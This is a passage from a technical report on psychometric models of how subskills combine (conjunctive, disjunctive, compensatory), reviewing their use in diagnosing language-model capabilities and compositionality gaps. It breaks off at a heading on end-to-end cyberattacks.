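DINO replaces the "and" with an "or", so anyone with at least one of the listed subskills succeeds with probability 1 − *s*, and everyone else with probability *g*. Templin and Henson introduced it in 2006 in an article on measuring psychological disorders, where the rule fits because either anxiety or depression can be enough to cause insomnia. *International Comparative Study of Statistics Learning Trajectories* calls DINO the most famous compensatory model, since one subskill makes up for the absence of the others. *Supervised diagnostic classification of cognitive attributes using data augmentation* distinguishes DINO, as a disjunctive model, from the additive model. This seems more useful, because a second subskill adds nothing under DINO but raises the probability of success under an additive rule.

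The generalized DINA model, G-DINA, contains all of these except NIDA's requirement that a subskill behave the same way in every item. *An Optimal Choice of Cognitive Diagnostic Model*, a study of a listening test, credits it to de la Torre. For three subskills the probability of a correct answer is

P = δ₀ + δ₁α₁ + δ₂α₂ + δ₃α₃ + δ₁₂α₁α₂ + δ₁₃α₁α₃ + δ₂₃α₂α₃ + δ₁₂₃α₁α₂α₃

Here δ₀ is the chance of success with none of the subskills. The next three terms are the gains from having each subskill on its own, and the remaining terms are extra gains or losses from having particular subskills together. In the example, DINA sets δ₀ to 0.20, δ₁₂₃ to 0.70 and the other terms to zero. The additive model has only δ₀ and the three single gains of 0.23. In DINO, each single gain is 0.70, each pair term is −0.70 and the triple term is 0.70, so the total never rises above 0.90.

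The general model uses the answers to estimate how the subskills combine, but it needs a separate probability for every combination of mastered subskills. An item with three subskills needs eight probabilities and one with five needs 32, while DINA needs two for either item. The general model can fit far better than DINA, as it did on the Chinese listening test in *Research on the Cognitive Diagnosis of Chinese Listening Comprehension Ability*.

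### Abilities that vary by degree

Many abilities are not simply present or absent. Multidimensional item response theory gives each test-taker a position θ on a continuous scale for each ability, and it has a compensatory and a noncompensatory form. Both use the logistic curve, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability:

logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The compensatory form adds the abilities inside a single curve. For two abilities,

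P = logistic(B₁θ₁ + B₂θ₂ − β)

where β is the item's difficulty and the *B* values state how strongly it draws on each ability. As with the weights of a composite score, the ratio of the *B* values is a fixed exchange rate.

The noncompensatory form gives each ability its own curve and difficulty, then multiplies the results:

P = logistic(θ₁ − β₁) × logistic(θ₂ − β₂)

Sympson published a model of this kind in 1978, and Whitely published another in 1980. Junker and Sijtsma describe a later version by Embretson, in which success on an item means success on each of several subtasks, and each subtask depends on one ability. Burden and colleagues' model of navigation and vision has the same structure.

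Suppose one test-taker is at 1 on both abilities and another is at 3 on the first and −1 on the second. The compensatory item has *B* values of 1 and a difficulty of 2, and both difficulties in the noncompensatory item are 0. Both people's abilities add up to 2, so the compensatory formula gives each a 50% chance. The noncompensatory formula gives the balanced person 0.73 × 0.73, or 53%, and the uneven person 0.95 × 0.27, or 26%.

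The gap widens as the uneven person's strong ability grows. If that ability rises from 3 to 10, the compensatory probability reaches 99.9%, while the noncompensatory probability rises only to 27%, the chance of completing the part that depends on the weak ability.

### Redefining the subskills

*Equivalency of the DINA Model and a Constrained General Diagnostic Model* (von Davier, 2011) proves that the conjunctive DINA model can be rewritten as a compensatory model by redefining the subskills and the Q-matrix. The two versions give the same probability to every pattern of answers, so no test result can favour one over the other.

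For example, an item that requires three subskills, A, B and C, can be rewritten in compensatory form by defining a new subskill, ABC, that a person has only if they have all three. The item then requires only ABC. The quantity inside the logistic curve is −1.39 for people without ABC and −1.39 + 3.58 for people with it, which gives probabilities of 0.20 and 0.90, as before. The formula is still a sum, but it includes only one subskill, so no other subskill can compensate for lacking it.

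The same method works on a whole test. The nine reasoning tasks each need a different combination of the six original subskills, so nine combined subskills, one for each task, would replace the original six. The analyst also has to exclude profiles that cannot occur. For instance, a child who has the combined subskill for five sticks must also have the one for three sticks.

A DINO item can also be turned into a DINA item, and vice versa, by swapping right and wrong answers and replacing each "has the subskill" with "lacks the subskill". In a DINO item, someone with none of the subskills answers wrongly with probability 1 − *g*, and everyone else answers wrongly with probability *s*. After the swap, a wrong answer counts as right, and lacking every subskill counts as having every subskill. The result is a DINA item whose slip is the old guess and whose guess is the old slip. For example,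 the DINO item in the table, with a slip of 0.1 and a guess of 0.2, becomes a DINA item with a slip of 0.2 and a guess of 0.1.

A burglar who has to get past a lock, an alarm and a safe faces a conjunctive task, because failing at any one of them stops the burglary. The owner's defence against the same burglary is disjunctive, because only one barrier has to hold.

Whether a task is conjunctive therefore depends on which subskills are listed and what counts as success. Calling a task conjunctive is incomplete without naming the subskills it requires. For example, a question appears to need one subskill if the list has the single entry "can solve quadratic equations", but the same question is disjunctive if the list separates factoring from the quadratic formula, since either method solves it.

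A suitable list of subskills can make any task look conjunctive or compensatory, so the claim that a task needs every subskill would be empty if evaluators could choose the list after seeing the answers. But if they can measure A, B and C separately, the claim that a task needs all three can be tested, because people who have A and B but lack C should do badly on it. Evaluators can measure the combined skill ABC only by setting the task itself or by testing its three parts. The possibility of rewriting the list is therefore a good reason to distrust a rule inferred from final answers alone, and a much weaker reason to distrust one based on separate tests of the parts.

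### Cognitive diagnosis of language models

In 2025 and 2026, several groups applied cognitive diagnosis to large language models. *From Scores to Skills* (Kuang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on accounting questions in the style of China's certified public accountant exam. *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (Liu, Xu and Gu, 2026) used existing results on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. *SKILLEVAL* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combined results from five benchmarks that cover mathematics, science, reasoning and instruction following. *Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) dealt mainly with mathematics.

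| Study | Language models | Questions | Subskills | How subskills combine in the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuang and colleagues | 30 | 210 | 70 | Sum over hidden factors |
| Liu and colleagues | 2,765 | 903 | 28 | DINA |
| Arda and colleagues | 3,811 | 9,523 | 100 | Neural network, any increasing rule |
| Zhang and colleagues | 41 | Three benchmarks | 35 | Neural network, any increasing rule |

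The studies filled in the Q-matrix differently. In Kuang and colleagues' study, an undergraduate, a master's student and an associate professor wrote three questions for each of 70 accounting concepts, checked one another's work and settled disagreements by discussion. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to propose the abilities and label each question. Subject experts reviewed the whole list of abilities and spot-checked a tenth of the labels.

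Arda and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, name the skills that each question needs, then grouped the resulting 13,276 descriptions by similarity into 100 groups. Three annotators judged 780 pairings of a question with a skill, and in 84% of them the majority agreed that the question required the skill. This supports the labels the model gave, but does not show whether it missed other skills that the questions need. The labels also changed when the model saw a worked solution. They overlapped by 0.37 with the labels from the question alone, on a scale where 1 means identical wording, while two runs without the solution overlapped by 0.73. Predictions were about equally accurate with 50, 100 or 500 groups, so predictive accuracy alone gives little help in choosing between a short list of skills and a long one.

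Before any labelling, Liu and colleagues used a text model to turn each question and its solution into a list of numbers, with similar questions getting similar numbers. They then grouped the questions into 28 clusters. Each cluster counted as one subskill, which a language model helped to name. In this starting Q-matrix every question needs exactly one subskill, so DINA, DINO and the additive model are identical. The conjunctive rule has an effect only where the fitting procedure adds a subskill because the answers support it. For a question about the smallest distance from a point to a curve, for example, the procedure kept "range of functions" and added "solve equations".

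Of the four studies, only theirs fits a conjunctive model, and they assume the conjunctive rule without testing it. They justify it by saying that multi-step mathematics problems commonly require several subskills together. They name the disjunctive and general alternatives but fit only DINA. Their simulations show that the method can recover subskills from artificial answers, but they generated those answers with DINA, so the simulations do not test whether real answers follow that model.

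The estimated error rates suggest that the 28 subskills leave a lot out. The average guess was 0.15 and the average slip was about 0.5, so a model with every subskill that a question supposedly needs still failed about half the time. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the questions, of which the language models solved only 26%. The analysis treats each subskill as either present or absent, so it cannot distinguish easy uses of a subskill from hard ones, and harder questions raise the slip. A missing entry in the Q-matrix would raise it too. If a question also needs long, error-free arithmetic, and half the models with the listed subskills cannot do it, the slip will be 0.5.

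Individual profiles are also uncertain. In simulations with 30 subskills, 1,000 questions and error rates of 0.3, the method got about 98% of the separate entries right but the complete profile right for only 51–61% of test-takers. The real data had similar numbers of subskills and questions, and a slightly smaller gap between the success rates of models with and without the required subskills. Ranking the language models by their average result over all subskills gives almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.96). The profiles add information about differences between subskills. DeepSeek models, for example, averaged 0.58 on common divisors and multiples but 0.20 on vector operations.

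Kuang and colleagues describe cognitive diagnosis models as assuming that a correct answer reflects possession of all the underlying skills, but the model they fit does not make this assumption. It gives each question and each language model a score on a set of hidden factors, multiplies the two scores for each factor and adds up the products. A high score on one factor can therefore offset a low score on another, as in compensatory item response theory. The model scored 94% on reproducing the observed answers, against 71% and 75% for two neural methods. However, none of the three was a conjunctive model, and this kind of comparison favors flexible models.

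Some of the results are hard to reconcile with plain accuracy. GLM4, a Chinese model, was estimated to have mastered 40 of the 70 concepts, more than any other model, but answered 63% of the questions correctly. One version of ByteDance's Doubao was estimated to have mastered 34 and answered 84% correctly. The 0.9 cut-off for mastery could produce this pattern if Doubao was good but not excellent on many concepts. Chance could also explain part of it, since there were three questions per concept.

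The neural networks of Arda and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues are based on the same earlier design, which relaxes the conjunctive rule. The network takes a model's estimated level on each skill that the question requires, subtracts the question's difficulty on that skill and passes the results through several layers. The weights in these layers cannot be negative, so a higher skill level never lowers the predicted chance of success. The design does not specify whether a strong skill can make up for a weak one, so the network can come close to an "and", an "or" or a sum, depending on the answers it is fitted to.

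Both groups evaluated their networks mainly by how well they predicted which answers would be correct. Their measure is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted chance of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues report 0.80 to 0.89 for new questions from the same benchmark and 0.77 to 0.86 across benchmarks, but their estimates were unreliable for abilities tested by fewer than ten questions. Arda and colleagues report 0.82 on questions for which the network had data on other models' answers and 0.72 on entirely new questions.

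On the questions already seen, a much simpler model with a single ability per language model did better, at 0.86, because it learns a separate difficulty for every question. So a model can predict well without any rule for combining skills. The 100 named skills do make the estimates stable. When Arda and colleagues retrained the network from different starting points, each skill's estimates correlated at 0.96 on average. The estimates of a rival model with unnamed abilities did not correlate before its axes were rotated to match.

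Arda and colleagues come closest to examining the rule itself. They take two questions that illustrate different patterns, group the language models by which of two skills each model has according to the network, and report how often each group answers correctly.

| Question | Both skills | First only | Second only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking who holds which book after a series of trades | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
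| Following a writing instruction | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.12 |

The book-trading question, which has been called conjunctive, requires following both the order of events and the objects. Under DINA, models lacking one or both skills would all have the same success rate, but here models with one skill succeed two or three times as often as models with neither. An additive rule also fits poorly, predicting 0.45 for models with both skills when the observed rate is 0.74. The reduced RUM fits almost perfectly. Lacking the first skill multiplies the chance of success by about 0.30 and lacking the second by about 0.45, which predicts the observed rate of 0.10 for models with neither.

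The paper calls the writing question compensatory because it considers either keeping to a word count or adapting dialogue in Urdu to be enough. But models with only the Urdu skill had a success rate of 0.42, which is too low to call that skill sufficient, and models with both skills did no better than models with only the word-count skill. The question looks more like one that requires the word-count skill, with some partial credit for something that goes along with the Urdu skill. Two hand-picked questions cannot show how common either pattern is, but they suggest that neither a pure "and" nor a pure "or" is a safe default for language models, even on questions that evaluators chose to illustrate them.

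## Testing which rule fits the data

To find out how subskills combine across many questions, an evaluator needs cases where the rules predict different results. Ordinary benchmark results contain few such cases.

### Why even profiles hide the rule

When a question draws on one subskill, every rule gives the same prediction, because there is nothing to combine. When it draws on two, the predictions still nearly agree for a system that is about equally good at both. The table shows this for the two continuous response models from the previous section. Both difficulties in the noncompensatory model are 0. The compensatory model gives each ability a weight of 0.6 and has a difficulty of 1.1, which keeps its predictions close to the noncompensatory model's when the two abilities are about equal.

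| First ability | Second ability | Noncompensatory | Compensatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.26 | 0.52 |

The models' predictions never differ by more than two percentage points for the five even systems. Measuring a success rate near one half to within one point takes about 10,000 questions, so an evaluator could not tell the models apart with a realistic test. The predictions differ by more than 25 points for the uneven system, so a few dozen questions would be enough.

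*Misspecifying Non-Compensatory as Compensatory IRT* (Tamano, Hino and Mochihashi, 2025; IRT is item response theory) cites two earlier studies that fitted compensatory and noncompensatory models to simulated noncompensatory answers. In both studies, the two kinds of model gave highly similar results, especially when the skills were strongly correlated and few test-takers therefore had uneven profiles.

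Another obstacle is that the answers alone do not determine which skills a compensatory model measures. A model with the abilities "arithmetic" and "vocabulary" gives the same predictions as one with "general level" and "difference between arithmetic and vocabulary", once the question weights change to match. *Singularities of Multidimensional Item Response Models* (2026) states the general result that if abilities follow a standard normal distribution, rotating their axes leaves the distribution of answers unchanged. An evaluator can ask whether arithmetic offsets vocabulary only after fixing the axes. The named skills of Arda and colleagues fix them. In the rival model with unnamed abilities, the estimates correlated at only 0.10 to 0.43 between training runs even after the best rotation, so rotation explains only part of the instability.

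### Measuring the parts and then the whole

A test that can distinguish the rules needs questions that isolate each subskill and questions that combine them. The isolating questions measure each system's subskills, and the combined questions show how those subskills together affect performance. The systems also need to have different weak subskills. If every system were strong at navigation and weak at vision, the combined questions would seem to test vision alone, whichever rule was true. All nine tasks in the children's reasoning test that Junker and Sijtsma analysed drew on at least two subskills, so none isolated a single subskill.

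Suppose a model solves 90% of the questions that need only subskill A and 80% of those that need only subskill B. If a combined question needs both, and success at one part is independent of success at the other, the model should solve 72% of the combined questions (0.9 × 0.8). Averaging the two rates would give 85%, and a rule under which either subskill is enough would give 98%. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the same product rule for a chain of *N* steps that each fail independently with probability ε. If every step has to be right, the chance of a correct final answer is (1 − ε)^*N*.

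If failures at the two parts are not independent, a task that needs both can have any success rate from 0.70 to 0.80. The rate is 0.70 if the model never fails at both parts of the same question, because the 10% of failures at A and the 20% at B then add up. It is 0.80 if the model also fails at B on every question where it fails at A.

An observed rate above 0.80 therefore contradicts the claim that the task needs both parts at their usual difficulty. Either one subskill can stand in for the other, or the combined question makes a part easier, for example because its wording gives a hint. A rate below 0.70 means combining the parts is harder than doing them separately. The task may need an unlisted third subskill, or the parts may interfere with each other.

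Success rates between 0.72 and 0.80 on the combined questions are hard to interpret, because failures on the two parts can coincide for reasons unrelated to the aggregation rule. Suppose half the questions are so easy that the model never fails them, and on the hard half its success rates on the two parts are 0.8 and 0.6. Its overall rates on the parts are still 0.9 and 0.8, but it will solve 0.74 of the combined questions even if success on the two parts is independent within each question.

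Scoring can have a similar effect. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026), Gemini Pro put its answer inside the required tags only 46.9% of the time, but those answers tended to satisfy all the constraints at once. If every tagged answer satisfied two constraints and the rest satisfied neither, the model's rate would be 47% on each constraint and on both together, while the product of the two rates is 22%.

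With 180 combined questions, the margin of error around 0.72 is about seven points, which is barely small enough to distinguish 0.72 from 0.80. A system with success rates of 0.9 and 0.3 on the two subskills gives a much clearer test, because the product predicts 0.27 and the average predicts 0.60.

### Comparing rules question by question

The general diagnosis model, G-DINA, makes such comparisons systematic. It splits the success rates on Arda and colleagues' book-trading question into a baseline of 0.10, gains of 0.23 and 0.12 for having one skill or the other, and a further gain of 0.29 for having both. An analyst can then test a simpler model by checking whether the terms it drops differ from zero by more than chance would explain. DINA drops the two single-skill gains, while the additive model drops the further gain for having both.

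The likelihood-ratio test fits both the general model and the special case, doubles the difference between their log-likelihoods, and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution. The degrees of freedom equal the number of terms the special case drops. For a question with three subskills, DINA drops six terms and the additive model drops four. The Wald test fits only the general model and compares its estimates of those terms with their standard errors.

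The likelihood-ratio test is slow because the analyst has to refit the model to the whole test for every question and every special case. *Two-Step Likelihood Ratio Test for Item-Level Model Comparison in Cognitive Diagnosis Models* proposes fitting the general model once, keeping its classification of the test-takers, and then estimating the special cases one question at a time. In one large simulated condition, this took 1.6 seconds instead of 475.

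The simulations in that article use five subskills, balanced so that each appears alone, in pairs and in triples as often as any other. They vary the true rule (DINA or additive), the number of questions (30 or 60), the number of test-takers (500, 1,000 or 2,000) and how sharply the questions separate test-takers with all the required subskills from those with none. Each of the 36 combinations has 200 simulated data sets.

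When success rates for test-takers with and without the required subskills differed by at least 60 points (0.8 against 0.2), every test rejected the wrong rule more than 80% of the time. When the difference was 40 points, the tests needed 1,000 or more test-takers or 60 questions to do as well, and in smaller samples they also rejected the true rule too often. The error rates Liu and colleagues estimated for language models imply a difference of only about 35 points, so testing the conjunctive rule on their data would require thousands of models.

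If the data reject both special cases, the true rule lies between or outside them, and if they reject neither, the test was too small. The simulations use the same Q-matrix to generate and analyse the answers, so they show how the tests perform when the analyst knows which subskills each question needs.

### What the wrong rule does to skill estimates

Analysts often fit a compensatory model by default. To measure the error this can cause, Tamano and colleagues simulated a million learners with two uncorrelated skills. Of the 120 problems, 10 needed only the first skill, 10 only the second and 100 both. They generated the answers with the noncompensatory model, then fitted the compensatory model and compared each learner's estimated skills with the true ones. The table gives the average error in the estimates of the first skill, in standard deviations of the true skill.

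| True second skill | First skill in lowest quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.05 |
| Third quarter | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.07 | −0.06 |
| Second quarter | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.05 | −0.14 |
| Lowest quarter | 0.17 | 0.01 | −0.12 | −0.39 |

The model makes its largest errors on learners who are strong in one skill and weak in the other. It underestimates their stronger skill, by 0.39 standard deviations when that is the first skill and by 0.44 when it is the second. It overestimates learners who are weak or middling in both skills by up to 0.20 standard deviations.

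The underestimates arise because the compensatory model lets strength in one skill make up for weakness in the other, while the problems require both. Take a problem that is hard on the first skill and easy on the second. Most learners who fail it lack the first skill, so the fitted model treats the problem as mainly a test of that skill. A learner who is strong in the first skill but very weak in the second also fails, and the fitting procedure then lowers its estimate of the learner's first skill, even though the second caused the failure. The same would happen to an AI system that wrote excellent exploits but could not move between machines. A compensatory model fitted to tasks that need both skills would underrate its exploit writing.

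The usual measures of uncertainty do not reveal that the model is wrong. Tamano and colleagues compared the standard formula for the variance of the question parameters, which assumes that the model is correct, with one that allows for a wrong model, and the results differed by only 0.3% to 1.5% on average. Correlation between the skills makes the bias rarer because fewer learners have uneven profiles, but those who do still get biased estimates. Tamano and colleagues expect the errors to reverse when someone fits a noncompensatory model to compensatory data, but they did not test this.

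Hooker and colleagues described another oddity of compensatory models in 2009. One more correct answer can lower the estimate of one of the skills. *On multidimensional item response theory* (2007) helps to explain why. It plots how well each pair of ability values accounts for one student's answers, and the plot forms a ridge. The answers locate the student well across the ridge but poorly along it, where raising one ability value and lowering the other barely changes the fit.

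Suppose a student's answers to questions that draw equally on both skills fix the sum of the two abilities at 2. If each ability has a standard normal distribution, the best estimate is 1 for each. The student then answers a hard question, with a difficulty of 2, that draws only on the second skill. A correct answer raises the estimate of the second skill to 1.33 and, because the sum stays at 2, lowers the first to 0.67. A wrong answer lowers the second to 0.88 and raises the first to 1.12. The student would therefore score higher on the first skill by answering wrongly.

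This inference is sound if the skills do compensate, because a student who had a lot of one skill needed less of the other to succeed. Under the noncompensatory model, the student's earlier successes would be evidence of both skills, and later evidence about the second would not lower the estimate of the first. Evidence about one skill would affect the estimate of the other only if the student had failed a question that needs both. A student who fails such a question, and then proves strong in the second skill, probably lacks the first. The choice of rule can change whether a correct answer counts for or against a skill.

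### The soft minimum and the Cambridge study

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, treat the aggregation rule as a matter of degree. They had two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, rate questions from 22 benchmarks from 0 to 5 on how much each demands of 18 cognitive capabilities. They dropped two capabilities on which the models' ratings disagreed too much. The other 16 often occurred together, so they merged them into eight dimensions, such as language, semantic memory (knowledge of facts) and object permanence (the understanding that things continue to exist out of sight). The final dataset had 19,535 questions.

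For each dimension *k* that a question draws on, the model computes a margin *m*, which is the system's capability minus the question's demand, both on a logarithmic scale. It then combines the margins with a soft minimum:

z = α − (1/τ) × ln[(e^(−τm₁) + … + e^(−τm_K)) / K]

Here *K* is the number of dimensions that the question draws on, and α is a constant. The logistic curve turns *z* into a probability of success. The temperature τ sets the rule. As τ approaches 0, *z* approaches α plus the plain average of the margins, and as τ grows, *z* approaches α plus the smallest margin. The table shows the effect of τ for a question that draws on two dimensions, with α = 0.

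| Temperature | Margins 0 and 0 | Margins 2 and −2 |
|---|---|---|
| τ near 0 (average) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| τ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| τ = 2 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| τ very large (weakest link) | 0.50 | 0.12 |

The soft minimum is the generalised mean in another form. Before the constant is added, e^*z* equals the generalised mean, with exponent −τ, of the ratios of capability to demand, so a temperature of 1 gives the harmonic mean.

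To choose a temperature, Prunty and colleagues drew 20 synthetic agents with known capabilities, simulated their answers to the whole battery at five temperatures, and tried to recover the capabilities from those answers. At each temperature, they adjusted α to keep the average success rate at 60%. They measured recovery as the correlation between true and estimated capabilities across the agents.

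| Temperature | Average recovery over the eight dimensions | Recovery of the worst dimension |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 0 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| τ = 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| τ = 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| τ = 1 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| τ = 2 | 0.85 | 0.72 |

They chose τ = 1 because it gave the highest recovery for the worst-recovered dimension. The gains came from the three dimensions that almost every question draws on. Recovery of language, for instance, rose from 0.67 to 0.90. Under averaging, a capability that every question needs at about the same low level adds nearly the same amount each time, so it is hard to estimate from the answers. Under a stricter rule, it becomes the limiting factor on some questions, and the answers to those questions make it easier to estimate. But recovery of instrumental reasoning, which covers cause and effect and the use of objects, fell from 0.89 to 0.76.

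These results do not show that real questions follow the chosen rule. Prunty and colleagues simulated and refitted the agents at the same temperature each time, and they state that this establishes internal recoverability but not empirical validity, which they leave to future work. The gain from 0.79 to 0.84 is also small for 20 agents, since a correlation of 0.84 in a sample that size has a 95% interval of roughly 0.63 to 0.93. A direct test would fit the answers of real systems at several temperatures and compare the predictions on held-out questions. Six AI systems had already answered the battery, so the data for a first attempt exist.

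The method builds on measurement layouts, the kind of model that Burden and colleagues used for navigation and vision. Because the task demands are known in advance, the analyst can infer a single system's profile from its own answers. In a harder recovery test of the layouts, one team invented 30 agents for a battery of object-permanence tasks, and another team built the layout and inferred the agents' profiles without having seen them.

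The second team described about 75% of the agents correctly. It did especially well on agents with one weak ability, the uneven profiles that matter most for telling the rules apart. It failed to spot agents that imitated object permanence by going to where they had last seen the reward. It also misread an agent that had object permanence only in tasks with cups. All the other object-permanence tasks had platforms, so the model wrongly counted some of the agent's failures as trouble with platforms. Among the 13 agents built only from features that the layout included, the typical error for object permanence was 0.13 on a 0–1 scale, compared with 0.28 for all 30. The exercise did not compare rival formulas, because the second team chose the products from its knowledge of the tasks.

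Prunty and colleagues use a separate exponent, *p*, to compare systems for a job. They asked 410 employees which capabilities matter for 18 kinds of work activity, and used the answers as weights in a generalised mean of each system's capabilities. They treat *p* as an assumption about how much compensation to accept, and use the geometric mean (*p* = 0) by default. When they varied *p* from −2 to 2, Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed first for 17 of the 18 activities and lost first place only in administrative work, at *p* = 2. On average, 11.8 of the 15 pairwise orderings of the six systems never changed.

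Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed in first place even though it had the highest estimate on only three of the eight dimensions. Planning and language, where it led, carry much of the weight in nearly every activity. The lower ranks changed more, with three to seven different orderings per activity. After allowing for uncertainty in the capability estimates and the weights, only about six of the 15 pairs of models were clearly distinguishable at the default setting. The sweep kept every capability estimate at τ = 1, so it does not show how the rankings would change under a different rule within questions.

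### Language models on single skills and on combinations

Several recent experiments test language models on single skills and then on combinations. Alazraki, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AgentCoMa*, wrote questions that need one commonsense choice and one arithmetic operation. For example, a garage holds certain numbers of power drills, hammers, extension cords, leaf blowers and screwdrivers, and the model has to say how many items go into a cabinet for electrical tools. Each question comes with its two steps as separate questions. They ran 61 language models on 180 test questions and also gave the questions to 45 people without special expertise. Four rows of their results, with the product of the two step rates added, look like this:

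| Test-taker | Choice alone | Arithmetic alone | Product | Both steps correct separately | Combined question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.9% | 96.1% | 90.2% | 90.0% | 73.3% |
| SimpleRL 32B | 95.6% | 97.8% | 93.5% | 93.9% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 90.6% | 80.6% | 73.0% | 72.2% | 34.4% |
| People | 84.4% | 89.4% | 75.5% | 78.9% | 82.8% |

For the three language models, the product of the two step rates almost equals the share of questions on which both separate steps were correct, so success at one step is nearly independent of success at the other. Their scores on the combined questions are 17 to 38 points lower than that share. The average, product and minimum of the two step rates all fail to account for this drop. Across the 16 models the paper reports in detail, the combined rate is 0.44 to 0.81 times the share with both steps correct. People showed no drop. They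 did slightly better on the combined questions, but the difference is within the margin of error.

The separate choice question asks outright which items belong in the cabinet, while the combined question leaves the model to notice that it has to choose before it counts. Noticing this may be a third subskill, in which case the task is still conjunctive but has more than two subskills. Alazraki and colleagues offer a related explanation. They found that questions mixing the two types of reasoning are relatively rare in training data, and that models tend to activate neurons associated only with mathematics. They found little or no gap on two older benchmarks whose steps are both factual or both arithmetic, where most failures came from failing one of the steps.

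Results of this kind go back to Press and colleagues, who introduced the term "compositionality gap" in their work on GPT-3. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) confirms the gap in newer models, including Llama 3. It defines the gap as the share of examples on which a model gets both steps right but the combination wrong. Alazraki and colleagues instead subtract the success rate on the combination from the rate at which a model gets both steps right. Their figure is smaller whenever a model solves some combinations despite failing a step, so the two measures are not directly comparable.

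A gap can also depend on how many calls to the model the evaluator allows. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reports that when a model had to apply two digit-manipulation skills in one call, it succeeded in only 0.9% to 6.4% of attempts, depending on the pair, although it was reliable at each skill alone. With a separate call for each skill, the rates were 88.2% to 100%, which is about what multiplying high individual success rates would predict. In one call, the model could also combine the same skills well with operations they had been paired with during training, although this comparison changed both the operation and its familiarity. A low one-call score is therefore weak evidence that an agent that can work in several steps would fail.

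Instruction-following allows a broader check because evaluators can easily pair many instructions. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) tests all 231 pairs of its instructions and sets aside 15 that are logically impossible, such as valid JSON with markdown headers. About 12% of the rest failed far more often than the single-instruction success rates predict. The paper's confidence interval, 4.6% to 11.6%, does not contain the 12% estimate, so the figure is approximate. By either the estimate or the interval, roughly nine in ten of the remaining pairs showed no such large interference.

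*SWE-IF* (2025) attributes its results on coding instructions entirely to the multiplication of single-instruction success rates. Most of the advanced models satisfied all constraints less than 50% of the time when there were three or more, and even the best satisfied a single instruction less than 90% of the time. But a model that satisfied each of three independent instructions nearly 90% of the time would satisfy all three about 70% of the time. For that rate to fall below 50%, the single-instruction rates would have to be below about 79%, or the instructions would have to interfere with one another.

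Adding examples of the simple tasks to a prompt does not reliably improve performance on the composite task. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that these examples could lower performance, because the models struggled to recognise the skills and assemble them in the right order.

These experiments suggest that multiplying single-skill rates gives a reasonable first prediction for many pairs of skills, but the prediction is often too high when a model has to combine unlike or unfamiliar skills in one call. They do not support a compensatory rule in general. In most of them, however, the single-skill rates were high, and few systems were strong in one skill and very weak in the other. Compensation would show most clearly in such systems.

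### Few independent systems, overlapping skills and machine-written labels

The item-level tests assume hundreds or thousands of independent test-takers, and AI evaluators seldom have that many. Kuang and colleagues had 30 language models, and Prunty and colleagues had six, all from Google or OpenAI. Arda and colleagues had 3,811, but a collection of that kind includes both base models and instruction-tuned versions, which share much of their training, so counting each version as a separate test-taker overstates the evidence. Kuang and colleagues warn that neural diagnosis models can overfit when there are few test-takers and many skills. An analyst can avoid the need for a large population by inferring one system's profile from thousands of its own answers, but must then assume a rule in advance.

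AI systems also tend to share their weak points. All six systems in Prunty and colleagues' study were strong on factual knowledge, and nearly all were weakest on object permanence or instrumental reasoning. The data therefore contain few pairs of systems with opposite strengths and weaknesses, which are the most useful pairs for telling the rules apart.

Correlated demands cause a related problem. Prunty and colleagues merged 16 capabilities into eight dimensions and averaged the demands within each. Working memory and cognitive flexibility, for example, share a dimension, so a low demand on one offsets a high demand on the other before the soft minimum applies. The model can no longer be used to test whether those two capabilities compensate for each other.

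*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) estimates one ability per benchmark for 134 models on eight benchmarks. It assumes that no question draws on more than one ability, as its method requires. According to the paper, a question that rewarded two abilities would blend them and could distort the results. Because of this assumption, the study can describe how abilities correlate but cannot show how they combine.

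Language models now write many of the Q-matrices, largely because of cost. *Curriculum Brain* (2026) describes building the matrix by hand as the main barrier to using diagnosis models at scale. Shortcuts in building the matrix can remove the evidence needed to test the rule. GPT-4o-mini listed an average of 2.9 skills per question for Arda and colleagues, but merging similar skills reduced the average to 1.5. At least half of the questions must then have only one skill, and all the rules give the same result for those questions.

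Errors in the matrix can also make one rule look like another. Suppose a question strictly requires both A and B, but the matrix lists A and C. Suppose also that 80% of systems with C have B, compared with 20% of systems without C, and that A is unrelated to both. Systems with A and C will succeed 80% of the time, those with A but not C will succeed 20% of the time, and those without A will always fail. An analyst would wrongly reject the conjunctive rule and conclude that A partly makes up for a missing C.

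Human experts can make the same mistake, but language models add another difficulty. The labels describe what a question would demand of a person, and Prunty and colleagues point out that an AI system may succeed in a different way. In coding, for example, they say that human programmers rely on planning and practised procedures, while AI systems often match statistical patterns. If so, a system that succeeds without a listed subskill may be using a route that the matrix omits. Evaluators can reduce this risk by building combined questions from their parts, as Alazraki and colleagues did, and by checking that systems which fail a part on its own usually fail the combined question too.

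## How subskills combine in an end-to-end cyberattack

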